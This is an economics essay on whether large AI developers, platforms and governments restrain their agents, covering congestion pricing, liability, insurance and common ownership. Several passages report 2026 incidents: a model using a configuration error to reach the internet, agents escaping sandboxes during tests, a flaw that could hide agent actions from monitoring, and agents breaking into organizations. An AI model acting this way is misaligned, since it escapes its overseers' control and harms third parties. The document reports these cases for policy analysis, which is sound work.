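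OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.) The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

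In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI seems to have directly borne little of the damage from the July attack. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, thought the economic damage was minimal. He had no reason to play it down, since his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged people to take the attack seriously. OpenAI did have to deal with the consequences. Experts told Forlini that the investigation probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents,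 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The company also had its reputation to protect. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports Altman saying that the shift towards safety would be worth its downsides to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. In British finance, firms that harmed third parties did not suffer reputational damage. AI developers may be different because their customers use the same models that misbehaved, and can imagine their own agents attacking somebody. A large developer has more customers to lose this way, though a small one might not survive a single scandal.

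Part of the danger was to OpenAI's own systems. During the September pause, the company had agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some succeeded, moved between its systems and reached the internet. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. A developer bears most of the damage when agents move freely through its own network, so it has a good reason to restrain them, but this reason applies to developers of any size.

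A much worse incident would test the size argument better. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a delay costs a developer $500 million and lowers the chance of a $300 billion loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay saves society as a whole $3 billion on average, six times its cost. But the developer gains only if it would bear more than a sixth of the loss. No developer seems likely to bear that much, and none can lose more than it owns.

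### Why did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development of any model that crossed a "Critical" threshold. In August the company decided that an unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the July attack, might have crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. If so, the company was partly keeping a commitment it had made before it knew what that would require.

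Publicity is another possible motive, particularly for the September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. But OpenAI dates the start of the pause to around 20 September, five days before the disclosure. The company may have widened the pause in between, so publicity could still explain part of it.

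Staff also seem to have played a part. OpenAI researchers had voiced the safety concerns behind the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). A developer that alarms its researchers may lose them, which also exposes it to harm. That risk depends on what the researchers believe and how easily they can find other jobs, rather than on how much of the harm from its agents the developer would bear.

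OpenAI did not wait for its rivals before either pause, but it complained about acting alone. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said on 30 November that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

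### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic claimed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of August, however, Anthropic had announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

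Anthropic took its largest step in November, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

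One purpose of the delay was to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. If thieves took them, Anthropic would lose its most valuable asset, and the thieves could use the model to harm other people. Anthropic alone would bear the loss of the asset, so it has a commercial reason to guard the weights even if it doesn't care about the harm to others. The other purpose was to improve *alignment*, getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Much of the benefit of better alignment goes to people outside the company.

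Critics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the new one. Anthropic still released new models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November, while postponing work that customers could not see. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the news.

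Still, the delay was probably real. Anthropic had disclosed it in a prospectus on 26 October as a risk that could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. A desire for publicity therefore explains why Anthropic announced the delay better than it explains why Anthropic chose to delay. Amodei says that Anthropic had also accepted a longer delay earlier, holding back its model Mythos from February to June and probably giving up much of a lead of several months.

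Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. But Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors, who want new models quickly. Olson's landowner likewise did less than would have been best for the whole group. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

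In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a different account of why restraint can benefit a company. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In Olson's terms this is a selective incentive, because only companies that adopt the practice get the reward. Amodei thinks the effect is stronger when the most careful company is also the leading one. Size would then encourage restraint through influence on other companies rather than through a larger share of the harm.

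Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also doubts that private incentives are enough. He considers legal liability vital but says it is insufficient on its own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policies offer stronger evidence about how it sees its own position. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. The policy it adopted in February 2026 limited that commitment to cases where it had a significant lead over its competitors. With such a lead, it could lose a few weeks and stay ahead, but it expected a pause without one to set it back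 too much.

Anthropic has also said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier do so in a way it can verify, according to an article in Lawfare. A principal that was better off restraining itself whatever others did would not need that condition, so Anthropic is behaving like a member of an intermediate group. techtrenches.dev dismissed Anthropic's first pledge of this kind as one it would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

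The companies then began to ask openly for coordination. After the July attack, a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Forlini describes the signatories as top safety experts, while Axios reports that all the leading AI companies joined forces to sign it. Either way, signing required little, and Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

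In his September essay, Amodei explicitly distinguished the steps Anthropic would take alone from those he wanted taken jointly. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, whatever its rivals did. He wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress with government support, and governments to negotiate agreements covering the rest of the world. The step Anthropic took alone did the least to slow its models down. He also argued that coordinated pacing would allow developers to do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he expected a company that paced itself alone to lose some.

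Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Evaluators could let each developer check that the others were holding back, which the companies on the booking site could not do. In November OpenAI also decided to publish a technical measure of its models' progress, even though the measure was commercially sensitive. But inspection has limits; for example, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

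Competition law is also an obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages developers from working together on safety. Amodei has asked for an American antitrust waiver, and Constantin adds that Europe has no authority from which developers could request one.

Even an agreement among all the American developers might leave out important rivals. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks China would probably have to agree as well. If he is right, a single developer's restraint does little to reduce the danger, and the share of the harm that developer bears hardly matters.

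In his second essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require risk assessments and testing, let authorities stop unsafe models, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These rules would increase the exposure of both his own company and its rivals. The proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and would leave smaller developers alone. That scope is hard to reconcile with some people's accusation that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself from competitors.

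Both companies, then, took fairly short or easy steps alone and asked others to join them in demanding ones. Olson's theory predicts this pattern if each developer's exposure share is above the threshold for a short pause but below the threshold for a long one. Companies that wanted good publicity without giving up much would behave the same way. Comparing developers of different sizes might help distinguish these explanations, but the incidents of 2026 do not allow that, because the other developers that reported break-ins by their models, Google and Meta, are also very large. Google's disclosure suggests that much can depend on exposure to publicity. Its models broke into three companies in May, and it disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

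### Amazon and other companies' shopping agents

Platforms face a different decision because most of the agents that trouble them belong to others. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon claimed that the agent entered accounts covertly and created security risks, and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block the agent because agents do not look at advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports both positions.

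Amazon may want to protect both its customers and its advertising income. If an agent leaks a password or orders the wrong thing, the customer may blame Amazon, which gives it some reason to prevent such mistakes. But a platform also loses money from agents that harm nobody else. Suppose an agent saves a shopper €3 worth of time by skipping the adverts and costs the platform €1 in advertising income. Together they are €2 better off, but the platform still gains by blocking the agent. Large exposure therefore gives a platform a reason to exclude agents that hurt it, including some that are good for its users.

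Amazon's motives would be clearer if it published a security standard and admitted any rival's agent that met it. A platform that still refused agents meeting its standard would probably be protecting its advertising. Resy's ban on booking bots is easier to defend, since those bots also harm diners and restaurants.

A federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken a federal anti-hacking law, because it was the user who accessed Amazon's site. It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

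Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but the ruling was about a temporary ban, and Amazon can still argue its case at trial (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, may therefore go too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. Amazon also says that the two companies agreed to pause this kind of shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, their informal agreement failed once Perplexity could hide what it was doing.

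The ruling matters for the size argument in two ways. First, a platform that cannot use hacking law has less power to exclude aggressive agents and protect restrained principals from them. Second, the court treated the shopper as the party using the agent. If other courts do the same when agents cause harm, responsibility will fall on millions of small principals rather than on the one company that designs their agent.

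None of this shows a platform restraining its own agents. Evidence of that would have to come from how a large platform's agents behave on other companies' websites, where the platform bears much less of the harm.

### Governments and their own agents

Governments act as regulators when they pass laws restricting companies' AI, like the restaurants that impose deposits on diners. They are principals only when they decide what their own agents may do. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it leads China. That remark was about regulation, so it is not evidence of how federal offices set up their own software.

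The US Senate limits its own use of AI agents. Its staff may use three chat tools for official work, but not agentic tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The rule excludes any tool that can reach internal drives, email or other Senate resources by itself, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster NPR. Senators would bear most of the harm if an agent leaked or deleted their files. The Senate adopted the rule without waiting for anyone else to do the same, although it prevents staff from handing work to agents.

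The Senate's rule is restraint out of self-interest, but size has little to do with it. A law firm with ten employees would have the same reason to keep agents out of its email. The rule does resemble a head office imposing one setting on every division, but ordinary caution about new software may explain it just as well.

In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they might send sensitive data to China. AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) places the order in the context of the US-China race for dominance in AI, so rivalry is a plausible motive alongside security. The department was worried about who might receive the government's data, rather than trying to stop its own agents from taking advantage of other people.

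The evidence suggests less restraint where the harm would fall on people outside the government. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter risk checks (FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*). Applicants would bear most of the harm of a mistaken rejection, though the agency would also lose a good candidate. In October an Agriculture Department official said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). These systems are not necessarily agents, but the second case shows how restraint can become impractical for a very large principal when it no longer has the staff to supervise.

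The Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, at the risk of losing a customer, and a federal judge granted a temporary injunction against the department in March 2026, according to *Two Anthropics*. The department may have objected mainly to a supplier setting conditions, and its request does not show that it would have used Claude for either purpose. Still, one of the largest principals in the world sought fewer limits on its AI, for uses that would mainly harm the people watched or attacked.

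## Is concentration a good way to get cooperative agents?

If large principals restrain their agents out of self-interest, a government could get more restraint by letting principals merge. On the booking site with six unequal companies, only the one with 40 agents restrained them, and the six together lost €480 a day. Suppose the two 15-agent companies merge. The new company bears €3 of the harm from each aggressive agent it runs and gains only €2, so it restrains all 30. The total loss falls to €240 a day, and if the three smallest companies also merge, it falls to zero.

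The two medium-sized companies could have reached the same result by agreement, but each would have had to trust the other, because neither could see whose agents were slowing the site. After a merger there is no partner to watch, and nobody has to measure the harm, trace it to its source or enforce a law against it. That is an advantage where no authority monitors what agents do. The benefit depends on head office controlling the agents' settings, and on smaller rivals not using the site capacity that the merged company frees up.

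### Higher prices

A company large enough to take into account the congestion it causes is often also large enough to raise its prices. Olson gives the example of a firm that cuts its output to keep prices up, which benefits the industry at its customers' expense. He calculates that in a market with a thousand equal firms, no firm would do this unless the elasticity of demand were a thousandth or less. Larger firms have more reason to cut output, so he thinks a few of them among many small ones can seriously misallocate resources.

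Suppose the elasticity of demand for the booking companies' services is 0.3. Under Olson's rule, which ignores production costs and rivals' reactions, a company gains from restricting its output once its share of sales exceeds 30 per cent. The threshold share for restraining its agents is 20 per cent. A company with a 25 per cent share would restrain its agents but not its output, while one with 40 per cent would restrain both. A competition authority might try to keep companies between the two thresholds, though there would be no such range if the elasticity were below 0.2. The safe range is also less clear when a service costs something to provide, because smaller companies then have some reason to restrict output too.

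The merger of the two medium-sized companies saved €240 a day. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the six companies had been selling 2,000 bookings a day for a fee of €3, and that each booking cost them €1 to provide. After the merger, the fee rises to €3.15 and sales fall to 1,900. The 100 lost bookings were worth about €208 more to customers than they cost to provide, so the merger still produces a net gain of about €32 a day. But the companies gain €325 while customers lose €293, so a regulator who cared mainly about customers would block the merger.

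Airports have problems with both congestion and market power. Pels and Verhoef, in *The Economics of Airport Congestion Pricing*, model two equal airlines on one route. Each takes into account the delay it causes its own flights and passengers, which is half of the total. But each also adds a mark-up to its fares because it has only one competitor. A regulator would want to charge the airlines for the delay they ignore and pay them to carry more passengers at lower fares. If an extra passenger causes €2 of delay to the other airline, and market power adds €5 to the fare, the best single charge is minus €3, a subsidy. The version published in 2004 concludes that the best charges are typically lower than congestion costs alone would suggest, and may be negative.

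*Congestion Pricing, Slot Sales and Slot Trading in Aviation* (Verhoef, 2008) finds that if governments are unwilling to subsidize dominant airlines, charging them nothing is better than charging them for congestion, because a charge would push fares even higher. The same could be true of a charge on AI agents in a market where a few companies already charge too much.

Silva and Verhoef (2011), in *Optimal Pricing of Flights and Passengers at Congested Airports*, show that a charge for each flight can reduce congestion while a separate subsidy for each passenger corrects the high fares. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a charge for each request to a shared site, alongside ordinary competition policy for the companies' prices. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires a regulator, and the main attraction of concentration was that it didn't need one.

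Small rivals can also keep a large company's prices down. In Brueckner and Van Dender's model, a leader that faces a fringe selling the same service cannot raise fares, because the fringe replaces every seat the leader withdraws. For the same reason, the leader has no incentive to limit congestion. A government that let a company grow so that it would show restraint could lose that restraint by relying on small rivals to protect customers.

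The objection is weaker when the principals sell nothing to the public. For example, if several university departments put their research agents under common management so that the agents don't overload a scientific database, the departments have no customers they could overcharge.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Principals with shared interests may also stop competing for workers or suppliers. Qi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract*, simulated this with two principals and one worker, whom Qi calls the "agent", as economists do. Each principal ran a project and chose what share of the project's revenue to keep, and the worker divided effort between the projects. All three were simple programs that learned by trial and error.

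When each principal profited only from its own project, both learned to keep the smallest share available, because otherwise the worker could put more effort into the other project. When they split their combined profits equally, they learned to keep more, leaving less for the worker. With partly shared profits, the result was in between. The principals could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

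Principals with pooled profits would, unsurprisingly, gain by taking more from the worker. Qi's contribution is to show that programs can learn this on their own. The programs are far simpler than current AI agents, and the preprint leaves the number of simulations blank in one of its tables, so the result is better read as an illustration than an estimate. But it suggests that a merged company might get its agents to squeeze suppliers just by rewarding them for the company's total profit, without ordering them to do it.

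Companies can also act together without merging if they use the same supplier of AI agents. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) examines competitors that hand their decisions to a common intermediary, such as a platform. It finds that the outcome depends largely on whether the intermediary can punish a client that leaves.

Suppose two hotels let the same supplier set their prices. Each earns €3,000 a day if both prices are high and €1,000 if both are low. If only one price is low, the cheaper hotel earns €5,000 and the other earns nothing. If the supplier can't punish a hotel for leaving, it can't keep both prices high, because either hotel would earn more by leaving and undercutting the other. But if the supplier can respond by cutting the remaining hotel's price, a hotel that leaves earns only €1,000, so both stay and their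 guests pay more.

The supplier could use the same power to make companies on the booking site restrain their agents. The hotels and these companies face the same kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, but they differ in who suffers when they escape it. A regulator who wanted to encourage shared suppliers would have to judge each agreement by its effect on outsiders. Not every shared supplier could bring about restraint, however. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that in a broad class of two-player contests, which can represent lawsuits and research races, an intermediary without the power to punish cannot get the players to ease off.

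Their work also helps in designing fines. In the hotel example, the obvious fine for a high price would be slightly more than €2,000 a day, since each hotel would then do worse with two high prices than with two low ones. But with a fine of €2,500, the supplier could let the hotels take turns charging the high price. Each day the cheaper hotel would earn €5,000 and the more expensive one would lose €2,500, an average of €1,250 each. The fine has to exceed €3,000 for competition to be the only result both hotels would accept.

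### Gentle inside, aggressive outside

A large principal can also make its agents cooperate with each other but stay aggressive towards everyone else's. Suppose a company runs 40 per cent of the agents in a market where agents meet at random to negotiate. If its agents cooperate in every meeting, 40 per cent of the market's aggression disappears. If they cooperate only with each other, aggression disappears only from meetings between two of the company's own agents, which make up 16 per cent of all meetings (40 per cent of 40 per cent).

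Larger companies would still reduce aggression in this market, but more slowly than their size suggests. If two companies each had 20 per cent of the agents, 8 per cent of all meetings would be between agents of the same company and therefore peaceful. A merger would double this to 16 per cent. But in the 48 per cent of meetings between the merged company and an outsider, the outsider would face an opponent with more money and information than either company had before. The same objection applies to concentrating AI agents under a national government, which may have little reason to spare any economy but its own.

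A company may profit from harm it cannot aim if that harm drives customers away from its rivals. In Silva and Verhoef's model, an airline that competes by setting fares counts less than the full delay to its own passengers, because an extra flight also delays the other airline's passengers and some of them switch. On the booking site, a company with 40 agents bears €4 of the harm from an aggressive agent and gains €2. If the other €6 of harm brings it €3 in profit from customers who leave slower rivals, its net loss from the harm falls to €1, which is less than the €2 gain, so it chooses aggression.

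A site could prevent agents from favouring their own company by hiding who owns each one. An agent that cannot recognize other agents from its company has to treat everybody alike, so the company again bears 40 per cent of the harm. The site would still need to know the owners to trace any damage. This might work for anonymous bidding or for booking delivery slots, but not where agents need to know whom they are dealing with. It also would not help with travel agents' bots that haggle only with hotels, because the company that owns the bots has no agents on the other side.

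Breaking up an existing large principal could still make agents more aggressive, and a competition authority should count that against a breakup. But letting principals grow to get restraint is a much riskier policy, because outsiders have no assurance that the restraint will extend to them. Where feasible, it is better to expose principals at their present size to more of the harm their agents cause.

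### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability raises the exposure of large and small principals alike, provided that someone can trace the harm. Kolt considers who should be liable, when, and what standard of care they should meet.

Applying ordinary agency law to AI agents could backfire. A principal's liability for a human agent's actions depends partly on how much control the principal has. If courts applied this rule directly to AI agents, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Large companies will often meet both tests, and they are already the most exposed to some harms.

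Kolt finds more useful guidance in a rule that makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Choosing an aggressive setting seems to fit this rule well, because the principal decides this before anything goes wrong. But the law normally covers only foreseeable harm, and he questions whether that limit suits such unpredictable agents.

The standard of care could also affect which companies build agents. Human agents with special skills have to meet a higher standard, so it seems natural to require the same of AI agents built for medicine or banking. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid specialized agents, leaving them to companies with less money to spend on safety. Liability would then shift risky work towards the principals least able to pay for the harm it causes.

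Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, is a possible remedy. Suppose a small firm has assets of €5,000, and an aggressive agent would earn it €300 a year but have a 1 per cent chance of causing €100,000 of damage. The expected harm is €1,000, so the firm should not run the agent. But the firm can lose only the €5,000 it owns, so even if courts always held it liable, its expected loss would be €50 and it would choose the aggressive agent. If the law required full insurance, an insurer would have to charge at least €1,000 to cover that agent, and the firm would choose a cooperative one with a lower premium.

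Insurance helps most with small principals, which have the least reason of their own to restrain their agents. It works only if the insurer can tell how the agents behave. An insurer that charged every customer the same premium would remove even the €50 incentive, because the firm would pay the same whichever agent it chose and the insurer would pay for the damage. Insurers would therefore need access to agents' settings or records of their actions, and would need to check that a firm did not switch to a more aggressive setting after buying the policy. They would also struggle to set premiums for new kinds of harm. Insurance covers only what courts award, so it would not cover harm that nobody can trace.

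### Charging for the harm that does not come back

A charge can make a principal account for all the harm its agent causes, without a lawsuit. If the agent adds harm *M* and the principal already bears a share *s* of it, the principal ignores the remaining (1 − *s*)*M*, so the charge should equal that amount. A principal with a 40 per cent share pays 0.6*M*, and one with a 10 per cent share pays 0.9*M*. On the booking site, *M* is €10 a day for each aggressive agent.

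| Company | Harm it bears itself (€) | Charge (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 agents | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10 |
| 15 agents | 1.50 | 8.50 | 10 |
| 10 agents | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10 |

Aggression earns each company only €2 per agent, so all of them now choose cooperative agents. A much smaller charge, anything above €1, would have persuaded even the companies with ten agents. But to set the smallest charge that works, a regulator has to know what each company gains from aggression, which the company has good reason to hide. To set the full charge, the regulator only has to estimate the harm and each company's share of it. The full charge also rightly permits an agent that earns €12 while doing €10 of harm.

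Charging larger companies less, and a monopoly nothing, is politically awkward. If a company with ten agents pays €9 for an act and its largest rival pays €6, the smaller company will call this a discount for dominance. Both face a total cost of €10, but the €4 that the larger company bears through slower service doesn't appear on any bill. Verhoef remarks that lower charges for larger airlines are probably not always an easy message politically.

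Small companies may have a more serious complaint. Verhoef finds that if one of two airlines has lower costs at every level of output, the ideal combination of charges and subsidies leaves only that airline in business. He notes that his model omits some of the waste that comes with market power, so small competitors may be more efficient than it suggests. A uniform charge doesn't generally drive out the higher-cost airline, and it looks fairer, but it can't reflect how much of the harm each airline already bears. Selling a limited number of landing slots at one price has the same effect. A website that charged every company the same price per request would face the same trade-off.

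The difference between large and small airlines may be smaller in practice. The charge of (1 − *s*)*M* assumes that each airline takes its rivals' output as given, so an airline with 75 per cent of the market pays a quarter of the harm from an extra flight. If airlines compete by setting fares instead, they take less account of the delay they cause to their own flights and should pay more. Using estimates of how airlines behaved on routes from Chicago, Silva and Verhoef calculate that the airline should pay between 55 and 77 per cent of the harm.

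A leader facing a fringe should pay the full *M*, because the fringe's response leaves the leader no reason to count even the harm it does to itself. In the earlier numerical example, where each unit of use had a net value of 12 minus total use, the best total was 6. One more unit there lowers the value of each of the 6 units by 1, so *M* is 6. If everyone pays 6 per unit, the fringe stops expanding when total use reaches 6, and the leader can no longer gain by using more.

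Now suppose the leader accounts for half of the use and pays only 3 per unit because of its size, while the fringe pays 6. Each unit the leader adds displaces one from the fringe and earns the leader 3, so the leader expands until the fringe is gone and the discount has created a monopoly. The fringe must also be charged, because if only the leader paid, small users would take its place and congestion would return.

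Between these cases, where a leader faces one rival of some size, Brueckner and Van Dender find that the leader should pay an intermediate amount, which is three-quarters of *M* if the two would ideally be of equal size and congestion costs rise in a straight line. A regulator of AI agents would seldom know which case applied. The simplest policy is to charge everyone the full *M*, and Silva and Verhoef's numerical examples suggest that this does nearly as well as the ideal charge when airlines compete on fares and their services are fairly close substitutes. But it charges large principals twice for part of the harm. The company with 40 agents would face a total cost of €14 for each aggressive one, so it would give up an agent that earned €12 and did only €10 of harm.

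A full charge for everyone is also harder to manipulate. *Manipulable Congestion Tolls* (Brueckner and Verhoef, 2008) points out an inconsistency in earlier work, which assumes that large users notice the congestion they cause themselves but overlook their effect on the charge they pay. With AI agents, manipulation could be very cheap. The company with 40 of the 100 agents might register another 100 idle agents. Its apparent share would rise to 70 per cent and its charge would fall from €6 to €3, although it would still bear only €4 of the harm. An aggressive agent that earned it €8 would then be worth running. A regulator could measure shares by actual use instead, but companies could inflate that too.

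Only someone with authority over the shared resource can impose charges. A site's owner may have that authority, but agents also use many sites in different countries. Pels and Verhoef found that regulators of different airports may not keep to an agreement on charges, and that when each acts alone, the result can be worse than having no charges.

### Shared owners instead of larger companies

Common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, could raise exposure without a merger or a regulator. Suppose an investment fund owns 10 per cent of every company on the booking site. When one of them makes an agent aggressive, the fund's share of the gain is 20 cents and its share of the harm is €1. The fund loses 80 cents, so it prefers restraint even from a company with a single agent. This holds even if the fund's stake is small, as long as it owns as much of the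 victims as of the company that gains.

The legal scholar Madison Condon (2020) made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner*. When an oil company pollutes, an investor with shares in most of the economy loses money on its other holdings, so it may gain by pressing the company to cut emissions even if the company's profits fall.

Some evidence suggests that large investors do this. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose funds own shares in most large listed companies. The three focused their contacts with management on large, high-emitting companies, and companies in which they held more shares later had lower emissions. This is a correlation, so those companies might have cut their emissions anyway.

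The incentive may also be weak. A fund manager earns only a fee on its clients' money, not the whole gain. If restraint by AI agents raised the value of a portfolio by €50 million and the annual fee were 0.1 per cent, the manager would earn an extra €50,000 a year. That would not pay for much investigation of how hundreds of companies set up their agents. Shareholders who own only one of the companies would want it to stay aggressive. And an investor has no financial reason to prevent harm to people and businesses outside its portfolio.

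If common ownership does influence companies, it may also weaken competition between them, much as pooled profits did in Qi's simulation. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that American air fares rose on routes where the competing airlines came to share more owners. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the evidence and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares rather than their ownership.

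The second finding is reassuring about fares, but it also gives less reason to expect shared owners to change how companies use AI agents. An investor might still influence the use of agents without influencing fares. It can openly ask every company in its portfolio to limit harmful requests to shared websites, whereas asking them all to raise prices would invite prosecution. Regulators could encourage investors to do this by requiring companies to publish how their agents behave, which would also make that behavior easier to check. The measure is modest, but it would leave the companies separate and competing for customers.
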